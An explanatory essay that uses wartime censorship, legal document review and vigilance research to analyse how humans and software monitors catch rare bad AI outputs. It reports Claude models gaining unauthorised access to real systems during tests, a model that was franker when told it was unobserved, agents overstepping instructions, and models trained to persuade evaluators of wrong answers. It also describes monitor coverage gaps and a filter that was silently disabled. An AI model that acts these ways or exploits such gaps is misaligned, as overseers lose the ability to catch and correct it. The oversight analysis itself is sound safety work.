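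These results depended on knowing what to look for and where. Agents using the indicators that worked on mail leaving New York for Europe found no spies in mail arriving in New York, or in Detroit and San Francisco. Survey No. 1 failed when the FBI extended it to Boston, Los Angeles, Seattle and Detroit. Even in the most successful programme, agents opened the mail of hundreds of innocent Americans for every letter that led to a spy. The whole table includes only a handful of spies, so it is weak evidence of exactly how much better one method was than another.

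### The chance of catching at least one

Random sampling has one great advantage over the other methods, which is that its chance of success can be calculated. Suppose there are *k* bad letters in the mail. The chance of catching a particular one is coverage × recall, so the chance of missing it is 1 − coverage × recall. If the letters are independent of each other, the chance of missing all *k* is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. Therefore:

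**chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − coverage × recall)^k**

Take a coverage of 1 in 60, which is within the French range, and assume a recall of 70 percent.

| Bad letters in the mail | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 60 | 51% |
| 200 | 90% |
| 400 | 99% |

Only the product of coverage and recall matters here. If readers go twice as fast but recognise half the share of the bad letters they see, the service catches no more bad letters than before.

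It is easy to assume independence when it doesn't hold. The French commissions checked each unit about once a month rather than drawing one letter in 60 every day. Suppose a commission reads half of one day's mail in a thirty-day month, which also gives a coverage of 1 in 60. If soldiers write 60 mutinous letters spread evenly over the month, the commission has about an even chance of catching at least one, as in the table. If they write all 60 in a single week, it will almost certainly catch at least one, but only if it checks the mail that week. The chance therefore falls to about 23 percent, although coverage, recall and the number of mutinous letters are the same.

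### When a sample finds nothing

If a reader finds nothing bad in a random sample, the base rate of bad items is probably low, and the larger the sample, the lower it is likely to be. By the rule of three, a reader who finds *n* clean items and no bad ones can be 95 percent confident that the base rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the base rate *p*, which gives roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *p* is small.

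3,000 clean letters put the base rate below about 0.1 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, 3,000 clean letters in a row would happen about one time in twenty. This assumes the reader misses nothing. With a recall of 70 percent, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.7), or about 0.14 percent.

Even the lower limit is not very reassuring for an AI system that produces a million outputs a day, because 0.1 percent of a million is 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, perfect reviewers would have to read three million outputs and find nothing, which would take 15,000 working days at 200 outputs a day.

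*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different kind of AI, programs that predict the results of experiments so that designers can skip some of them. Certifying a failure rate of 1 percent or less with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 audit rounds, as the rule of three predicts.

Designers use these programs to rank many candidates and pick the top one, whose score is often too high by mistake. In the same work, a standard statistical guarantee, set to fail at most 20 percent of the time, held for candidates chosen at random but failed for the top-ranked candidate in up to 99 percent of deployments. Reviewers of AI outputs could likewise be misled if they sample from everything a coding agent drafts when the damage comes from the small part that people put into use.

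### Dividing the readers

A service can combine the methods. The imaginary office receives 100,000 letters a day, ten of them bad. Its examiners can read 20,000 and catch half of the bad letters they read. If the watch list and the risky routes together account for 10,000 letters, six of them bad, the office can read all of those and a random 10,000 of the other 90,000.

The office can expect to catch three bad letters a day in the suspicious pile and about 0.2 in the random one. If it chose all 20,000 letters at random, it could expect to catch one. The half of the examiners who read the random pile make only 7 percent of the catches, so a director who needed to save money would probably cut the random reading first.

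That would be a mistake, because only the random reading would reveal a change in the other 90,000 letters. The office reads a ninth of them and recognises half of the bad ones it reads, so each catch represents about eighteen bad letters. If catches in the random pile rose from one every four or five days to one a day, the director would know that the watch list and the routes were out of date. A smaller random sample might be enough, but it would take longer to show the change.

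*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI companies. It proposes checks on whether people still understand the research that AI produces for them. Auditors would choose some work because it is important or new, or because automated measures suggest that nobody has reviewed it properly. They would choose some at random to track trends.

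### What sampled audits of AI outputs can catch

A sampled audit, in which people closely review a random fraction of a system's outputs, can reveal a habit but will usually miss a single disastrous act. *Comprehension Audits* mainly addresses a habit, a general loss of understanding across an organisation. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in a hundred would fail, the chance is 16 percent.

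Four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 show how hard rare acts are to find. In seven cybersecurity test runs, several of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic eventually used software to scan about 481 million transcripts of what its models had done, and found no other cases as severe.

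Suppose people had looked for those seven runs by reading transcripts at random, with a recall of 70 percent. After reading a million transcripts, they would have had about a 1 percent chance of catching any of them. They would have had to read about 65 million for an even chance. The 70 percent figure is also generous, since each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic first found three of the incidents in a much smaller search, which selected transcripts much as a censor selects mail by route. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, only 0.03 percent of the number it scanned later. But it left out some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside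 organisation that evaluates AI models. Selection by route worked very well except on the routes the company had missed, where it caught nothing.

The investigation also found a parallel to the silence of the 109th Regiment. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. If models are less frank when they expect an audience, a random sample of their explanations will understate some problems, however large the sample is.

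In the recent cases where developers have given numbers, people read very little, and software chose most of what they read. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's account of monitoring coding agents inside the company, in which the system checked tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or one in 20,000 if there were 20 million runs, set off moderate-severity alerts and went to staff for review. Many of those came from deliberate tests.

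Anthropic's staff read an even smaller share after the company discovered that it had run contractors' chats without its usual bioweapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the company's August 2026 risk report, software checked everything people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

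By the rule of three, 30 clean transcripts still allow for a problem in up to about 10 percent of that red-teaming pile, or some 38 transcripts. Staff drew the random sample only from flagged chats, so it also provides no evidence about the millions of chats that the software did not flag.

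## Using software to pick what people read

A clerk with a watch list had only the names and addresses on an envelope to go by, but a program can process the full text of every message before anyone decides which ones to read. In automated triage, the program scores each output by how likely it is to be bad, and the operators choose a threshold. Every output that scores above the threshold goes to a person, who makes the decision.

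A program could flag even the first letter from a spy who wasn't on any list, if something in the text looked wrong. The simplest programs search for particular words, and others learn from examples that people have labelled. Many of the newest are language models with written instructions on what to look for.

The threshold depends partly on staffing. If operators lower it, the program flags more of the bad outputs but also sends people more harmless ones. A company with five reviewers who each judge 200 outputs a day might send them the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs each day.

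### Ten bad outputs in a million

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs a day, of which ten are bad. A program that catches 90 percent of bad outputs flags nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless outputs, that adds about 10,000 more. Only about one in 1,100 flagged outputs is then bad, even though the program classifies 99 percent of all outputs correctly.

| False alarm rate | Harmless outputs flagged | Bad outputs flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are bad | Reviewers needed at 200 a day |
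|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,112 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 | 1, part-time |

When bad outputs are this rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on false alarms, so cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten cuts the number of reviewers needed by about the same factor. Raising the program's recall from 90 to 99 percent would add less than one bad output a day to what they review.

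Even the worst program in the table does far better than random selection. A random 10,000 outputs would contain a bad one about once every ten days, while the program's 10,000 contain nine every day. The program's recall replaces coverage in the formula for expected catches, so if reviewers recognise half of the bad outputs they see, they catch 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 a day.

The table overstates the benefit of a lower false alarm rate, because operators who achieve it by raising the threshold usually lose some recall. Suppose recall falls from 90 to 60 percent as the false alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent. Five reviewers would then catch three bad outputs a day, while fifty would have caught 4.5 at the lower threshold. Whether the extra 1.5 are worth 45 more salaries depends on how much damage a bad output does.

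Operators can also run a second program on whatever the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 harmless outputs and eight bad ones would remain. In practice, the two programs will often make the same mistakes. For example, both are likely to flag a chemistry student's innocent question about a toxin.

### Lawyers against software

The closest measured comparison between people and software comes from American legal disputes, in which each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. Lawyers call these documents "responsive". Researchers score a review by its recall, the share of responsive documents it finds, and its precision, the share of the documents it selects that are responsive.

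Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, started from a review that the telephone company Verizon had carried out for the US Justice Department when buying its competitor MCI. In about four months, 225 lawyers had gone through 1.6 million documents at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 a document. If all of them worked every day, each averaged about 59 documents a day, well within the range for wartime examiners.

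About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random 5,000 of the documents again, without knowing what the first lawyers had decided. Two companies also ran their software on 1.8 million documents. The study scored all four against the original lawyers' decisions:

| Second review | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Team A (people) | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Team B (people) | 53.9% | 18.3% |
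| System C (software) | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| System D (software) | 52.7% | 29.5% |

Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was at least as accurate as a second human review. They also warned that nobody knew which documents were truly responsive, and that one of the two systems had used the new teams' decisions.

How well the human teams score depends heavily on the choice of standard. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, recalculated the teams' scores using the rulings of a senior Verizon lawyer, who had settled the cases where the two teams disagreed. Team A's recall rose to 77.1 percent and Team B's to 83.6 percent. That standard inflates the scores, because it counts any mistake both teams made as correct. The lawyer, Patrick Oot, was also one of the three people who wrote the original study.

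### The Enron emails

Grossman and Cormack's own comparison had a better standard. It used a 2009 exercise sponsored by NIST, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that matched invented legal requests. Law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Teams could appeal those judgments to a senior lawyer, whose ruling was final.

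Grossman and Cormack looked at five searches by two teams, one from the search company H5 and one from the University of Waterloo. The teams used software to choose which documents to read, and read 1.9 percent of the collection on average. Grossman and Cormack compared the teams' results with an estimate of how the students and professionals would have done if they had read everything.

| Method | Average recall | Average precision |
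|---|---|---|
| Software chooses, people read a small part | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| People read everything (estimated) | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in recall could have been due to chance, but the difference in precision was much too large for that. The human readers were also very uneven, with recall of about 80 percent on one request and 25 percent on another.

People still did a lot of the work in the software-assisted searches. Someone at Waterloo looked at every document the team handed over. In the main phase, reviewers went through about 50,000 documents, recording each decision with a single keystroke. They spent three seconds on each document, about as long as an FBI agent in New York spent on an envelope.

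On one request, for documents about destroying evidence, the human readers wrongly selected about 0.4 percent of the irrelevant documents and H5 about 0.06 percent (both calculated from the published figures). So a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is realistic, at least for a team like H5, which had seven or eight weeks and read 20,000 documents for that one request.

The result should be discounted somewhat because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams in the exercise that they thought were the most likely to show software doing well, and Cormack's own team carried out four of the five searches. An ordinary team with ordinary software might do worse. But the human readers had more detailed guidance than the teams, and their sample contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, which may have made their job easier.

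The two also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They attributed 65 percent of the rejections to plain mistakes and 4 percent to reasonable disagreement. One reviewer had rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until eleven in the morning. Other researchers dispute the pair's general view that human error explains most disagreement between reviewers, because they think relevance is inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012).

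The biggest difference between the Enron exercise and AI review is the base rate. In the Enron exercise, typically several emails in a thousand met a request, which is hundreds of times the rate of ten in a million in the example above. Enron's employees also weren't writing to get past this kind of software.

### Putting people after the software

Lawyers have disagreed for years about whether people should check what the software selects. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) criticized courts and lawyers for reading too much into the Enron study. They argued that the study could not show that software alone beats human readers, because people had helped the software teams. That criticism seems right, but the human help makes the study more useful here, since AI developers also combine software and people.

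Their own evidence came from a case with millions of documents. They had experts reassess a sample of 1,602 documents that software had selected and lawyers had then read. The lawyers had raised precision from 77.8 to 86.0 percent and lowered recall from 75 to 71.6 percent. An earlier version of the article had put precision at 96.4 percent, until Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, pointed out a mistake in the data. They called the corrected result "unremarkable" because human review after software trades recall for precision.

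That trade-off may suit a law firm that wants to avoid handing over irrelevant papers. It suits someone looking for dangerous outputs less well, because each bad item a reader wrongly clears is one the software had already found.

The same issue came up in June 2026, when Keeling and other colleagues published a test of a language-model tool for the law firm Redgrave. The tool and a 24-person team using older software searched the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The tool found 88 percent of the responsive documents, and the team found 64 percent. Cameron predicted in *Gen AI TAR* that vendors would soon put these numbers in their slides.

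Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, showed that the two numbers measure different things. The 88 percent was for the tool alone. The 64 percent counted only documents that the older software had selected *and* junior lawyers had then approved. Comparing like with like gives a very different picture:

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with the language-model tool | Recall with the older software |
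|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 88% | 97% |
| Junior lawyers, on what the software selected | 60% | 64% |

The junior lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have raised the combined recall above about two thirds. The 97 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had sent the lawyers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. The language-model tool selected only about 10,000, judging by its precision. But Cormack and Grossman compared the methods at different cutoffs and found that the remaining differences had little practical significance. They invented a rival method that did well in their analysis, so they have a stake in the result. The estimates also rest on just 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample.

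Suppose reviewers recognise two thirds of the bad AI outputs they see. If the program passes them 97 percent of all bad outputs instead of 88 percent, the share caught overall rises from about 59 to 65 percent. If the program stays at 88 percent but reviewers recognise 80 percent of the bad outputs they see, the share caught rises to about 70 percent. A company with a good program may therefore gain more from training its reviewers or giving them more time than from improving the program.

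### What AI developers have reported

AI developers publish much less about their monitors than lawyers have published about theirs. One of the more detailed accounts is in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. ai.rud.is (2026) reproduced the report's figures for how much of the company's apparently internal AI traffic goes through monitors. The monitors are Claude models.

| Kind of traffic | What the monitor receives | Share monitored |
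|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

This is selection by route, with software doing the first check. The monitor covers high-impact actions by coding agents at more than a thousand times the rate for the "everything else" category. A second stage filters out false alarms, leaving about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. If each run took half an hour, one person could read them all. If each took twelve hours, like the log of 3,000 commands in the earlier estimate, Anthropic would need about fifteen people. The company admits that the monitoring doesn't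 cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it.

OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents are almost the same, at about 1,000 conversations in five months, or roughly 46 a week. This may be a coincidence, but a small team can carefully read about a few dozen cases a week, and both companies may have adjusted their systems until the queue was manageable.

Anthropic's search for models that had broken into real systems shows how many transcripts software can flag when a company needs to miss as little as possible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent of the total. One person reading 200 a day would have needed 46,000 working days to get through them, so the company also used its own models to examine them more closely. Even if all seven of the runs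 that broke in were flagged, they made up about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

These figures give the size of the pile but not the monitor's recall. Published cases of misuse don't help much in estimating recall either. Anthropic (2026) described suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors in its September threat report, but it chose the cases for being notable and novel. AI control researchers propose using scarce human audits on the outputs that a trusted model rates most suspicious.

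A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. The bioweapons filters on Anthropic's contractor chats had a gap for almost a year because of one setting meant only for internal use. The Next Web reported that the setting turned off both blocking and logging, so no flagged chat could reach a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access during that time. The reviewers' queue was empty, as it would have been if all 133 million exchanges had been harmless. A seeded test, in which staff send a message that should trigger the filter, would probably have exposed the fault on the first day.

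### When software and readers miss the same things

An early warning about shared blind spots came from a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, which Roitblat and colleagues describe. Lawyers and search specialists searched about 40,000 documents about an accident in which a San Francisco train failed to stop at the end of the line. They thought they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20 percent. The program looked only for the words they expected people to use, so it missed documents that used words they hadn't thought of. Some documents called the accident an "event", a "situation" or "the unfortunate incident", and a search for "accident" would not find those.

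Programs that learn from people's decisions can pick up their mistakes in the same way, but if tired reviewers make random errors, a program that learns from thousands of decisions may average them out. Cormack and Grossman found some evidence of this in the opioid documents. They gave a program 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, and its selections were slightly closer to the expert's than the lawyers' own were. But if all the lawyers had misunderstood the request in the same way, the program would have learned the misunderstanding.

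Shared blind spots also make it unreliable to check the program by having people read a random sample of what it did not flag. Suppose there are 18 bad outputs. The program flags nine, and the other nine are of a kind that neither the program nor the reviewers recognise. However many unflagged outputs the reviewers read, they find nothing wrong, so they would estimate the program's recall at 100 percent when it is really 50 percent.

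A language model that monitors another from the same family may also make the same mistakes about which outputs are acceptable, because the two may have learned from much of the same text and had similar training afterwards. A monitor from another company might help, and so might a simple rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as blocking any command that deletes a backup.

### Readers who trust the score

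A reviewer who knows that software has flagged something may start by assuming it is bad. In the case that Keeling and colleagues studied, the lawyers accepted 194 (55 percent) of the 355 documents in the sample that the software had wrongly selected. They may have been deferring to the software, or they may have made the same mistake independently, because these were the irrelevant documents that looked most like relevant ones.

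When bad items are very rare, the opposite mistake, clearing outputs without reading them carefully, is probably more dangerous. If only one flagged output in 1,112 is bad, a reviewer who clears everything unread is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even a conscientious reviewer might start skimming after a few weeks of false alarms. At one in 12, the same reviewer would see a bad output several times a day and have a reason to keep looking. So a lower false alarm rate may help reviewers catch a larger share of the bad outputs as well as save them time, although the legal studies did not test this.

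Operators can reduce deference by hiding the scores, but the order of the queue can also hint at them. Waterloo's reviewers worked down from the highest score, so they could guess how a document had scored from when it appeared. Shuffling the queue and adding some unflagged outputs would make that harder, but reviewers would have more to read, and urgent cases might wait longer.

### Checks that replace reading

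Software can check a few kinds of output by itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics.

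In this kind of proof, the author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and what came before, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Someone who trusts that program doesn't need to read the proof. They still have to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure the code proves what the paper claims, but these are usually much shorter.

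Forty-five percent of 722 papers is about 325, which leaves 397 whose proofs somebody has to read. At three days of expert work per paper, the figure assumed earlier for conference submissions, reading them would take about 1,200 days instead of nearly 2,200, plus time to check the theorem statements in the other 325.

Triage saves work by leaving most outputs unread, and some of those will be bad. With a proof checker, people can leave a proof unread because software has verified all of it. This works however rare wrong proofs are, because there is no threshold to set and there are no false alarms to sort through.

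Automatic checking works only where someone can define exactly what counts as correct. The internment camps had one such rule, a limit of twenty-four lines per letter, which a clerk could enforce without reading the letter. Nobody could have written an exact rule for recognising a sailing date in family news. Software can likewise verify that an AI-written program sorts a list correctly, but not that an AI's reply to a worried patient was good advice. Where an exact check exists, a company can apply it to every output and keep its reviewers' time for the rest.

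## How often readers misjudge what they read

When no exact check exists, someone has to read the item and judge it, and readers misjudge some of what they read. The examples so far have assumed that a reader recognises 50 or 70 percent of the bad items. Wartime evidence can't confirm those figures, because it consists mostly of complaints and of quarrels between agencies. Psychology experiments and recent tests with AI do provide recognition rates, and some are far below 50 percent.

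### Political remarks in New Zealand letters

In March 1944, New Zealand's parliament set up a committee to look into members' complaints about the censorship of private letters. The House of Representatives' *Postal Censorship Committee (Report of the)* (1944) describes a service of about 250 censors and reproduces their confidential instructions.

In December 1939, censors were instructed to cut political views that were exaggerated, likely to mislead or likely to damage the country's reputation. Almost any criticism of a government could fit that description. Within two months, a newspaper published a complaint that censors were removing purely political criticism from letters to England. The Controller of Censorship, G. Macnamara, then told his staff that legitimate criticism of the government was not a matter for censorship, and conceded that some of them had perhaps been "a little hard".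 For a while, censors were to mark objectionable passages in pencil and leave the decision to a senior colleague.

The new rule still left a lot to judgment. Macnamara gave "corrupt Government" as an example of a phrase that damaged the nation. A voter who believed ministers were taking bribes would have called it legitimate criticism, and a censor could have defended either decision.

The committee's cases were mostly small. A sailor whose father had written from Waipawa worked out that the censor had removed something political and of no real importance. A man in Wellington wrote to his son in the Middle East and got back a page of the letter, with part of a sentence cut from between remarks on the general election. In Cairo, somebody pinned up a censored airmail letter in the officers' club beside its uncensored duplicate, which had gone by sea. Officers who saw the two thought the cut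 was senseless. The two copies don't prove that two censors disagreed, because New Zealand checked all airmail but not all other letters, and perhaps nobody had opened the copy sent by sea.

Some complaints did not involve mistakes. One father's letter to a prisoner of war came back because it was longer than the single sheet an international convention allowed. The committee concluded that censors had made some "errors of judgment" but had not seriously departed from their instructions.

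The inquiry gave no error rate, and it could not have calculated one from complaints. Every case it listed was about censors opening, cutting or stopping too much. A family would notice a hole in a letter but would not complain that a censor had missed the name of a ship. The inquiry therefore provides evidence about false alarms but almost none about recall, the share of prohibited material that censors caught. An AI company that judged its reviewers by users' complaints would have the same problem.

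### Two rule books for the same letters

American censors disagreed with each other more openly. According to Fiset, the Immigration and Naturalization Service's own censors in the internment camps passed more than 98 percent of the letters they examined, untouched or with minor cuts. The camps' international mail then went to the Office of Censorship's prisoner-of-war unit, which read it again under different rules. The unit returned many letters weeks or months after the camp censors had passed them. A writer could break the rules by mentioning the cold weather, adding a greeting to a third person or enclosing a harmless photograph.

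While Fort Missoula was temporarily limiting Italians to one letter a week, a seaman told a correspondent that he could write only one. The prisoner-of-war unit returned his letter with a note saying that the regulations permitted two. In May 1945 the unit returned nearly 1,800 letters from Japanese internees at Santa Fe because they were in ordinary airmail envelopes, even though the officer in charge of the camp had approved the envelopes.

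It is hard to say that anyone misjudged these letters, because each office applied its own rules more or less correctly and the rules differed. Counting the returned letters would measure disagreement between the offices, but measuring accuracy would require a set of letters whose correct treatment both offices accepted.

When two readers apply the same rules but disagree on whether to pass a letter, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. If two censors disagree about 10 percent of letters, their error rates average at least 5 percent. Even this estimate isn't possible for the internment mail.

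Agreement is even less informative when nearly everything is harmless. Suppose two censors each stop 2 percent of letters at random, without reading any. They will agree on about 96 percent of the letters (0.98² + 0.02²) by chance alone.

A week or so of training probably did little to make American examiners' judgments consistent. They had to learn the forbidden subjects (the camps' list had twenty-two) and, according to McDaniel, how to recognise odd handwriting, since a spy could easily change his return address. That left little time to learn how a senior censor would decide borderline cases, which people usually learn by seeing many of them decided.

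### Watching for rare signals

Readers also miss things that break a clear rule. The best-known research on this began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why British airmen were overlooking German submarines on their radar screens. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe the laboratory test he designed and published in 1948. Observers watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps around a blank white background, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch.

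Researchers still disagree about why. Observers may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one, or they may start demanding stronger evidence before they report anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each item gives the reader an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmless items produce impressions scattered around 0 in a bell curve, and bad items produce impressions scattered around a higher value, *d′*, which measures the reader's ability to tell them apart. The reader flags anything above a threshold, *c*. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

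**recall = Φ(*d′* − *c*) and false alarm rate = Φ(−*c*)**

The values below are invented to show the difference.

| Reader | *d′* | *c* | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Demands stronger evidence | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to tell items apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

A reader's recall can fall to 50 percent because the reader demands stronger evidence before flagging something or because the reader has become less able to spot problems. False alarms fall only in the first case, so a manager who tracks only misses can't tell which has happened. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several recent studies in which a higher threshold for evidence and brief lapses of attention accounted for more of the decline than any loss of ability.

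Rarity also seems to raise the threshold for flagging something. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures, a little like airport X-rays, for a target object. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff replicated the finding in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and then eliminated most of the effect. They asked twenty young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

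| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. Without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70 to 0.06 percent as tools became rarer, which is what a higher threshold would produce. The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and twenty tools per person in the condition where tools were rarest.

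Other remedies have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention, which a correction key would not fix.

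Experts also misjudge what they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which had cancer. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, in the trade publication HealthManagement, the hospital's readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in daily practice, while the six radiologists missed 12 percent.

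The effect doesn't always appear. Fleck and Mitroff mention a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

People can also miss a rare kind of target even when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 percent of the targets that turned up more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer checking AI outputs for a long list of faults may see some kinds often enough to stay alert, but have effectively stopped looking for the most dangerous kind because it is so rare.

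### From pictures to letters

An examiner could reread a suspicious sentence, whereas a double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in an instant. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical images, which stay in view until the doctor moves on. The clock test is therefore a better model for watching an agent's actions scroll past than for reading a letter.

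Speed also affects how often people make mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubt that hasty answers explain many missed tumours. A censor reading 80 letters a day worked at closer to a radiologist's pace, but a programmer approving an agent's commands one after another may spend only a few seconds on each, as the participants did.

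The most important difference is that people can identify a hammer from the picture alone, but the meaning of a sentence depends on facts outside it. "Your cousin leaves on Tuesday" is harmless unless the cousin is in the navy, which even an alert examiner may not know after reading every word.

Some evidence suggests that readers are more likely to miss a problem in text when such problems are rare. In a simulated office job, participants handled 300 emails, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 percent of the messages than when they made up 5 or 20 percent. At 1 percent, however, each person saw only three attacks. The direction of the effect probably carries over to letters and AI outputs, but the 30 percent miss rate for pictures of tools is not a reliable estimate for reviewers of text.

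### Approving an agent's commands

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are making mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous requests approves 99.9 percent. The rejected plans don't prove that users check carefully for safety either, since users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently. But the rejections do suggest that people will push back when the question is worth their attention.

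Anthropic also measured recall directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the company's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

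| Who caught the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The first and last rows follow from the published totals. Combining the testers with the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent (6 of 116) of those it let through. They were therefore less useful where the classifier needed help, although six cases are too few to say by how much.

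The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier did better. But in an earlier post, the company reported that the classifier had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. This is compatible with the classifier doing better than the testers if few users are that careful.

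Tiredness explains only part of the result. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Even if Anthropic had replaced every tester after a few minutes, the testers would still have approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Nobody reviews the actions that run without a request, even if the user would have been careful.

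### Judging finished work

A person who reviews only the finished answer makes fewer decisions, but each is harder. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training can make these decisions harder still. They trained language models to win human approval on reading questions and programming problems. The models got better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer, but not at the tasks themselves, so evaluators accepted more wrong answers. Those models were much weaker than today's, and recent studies have turned to agents that carry out whole tasks.

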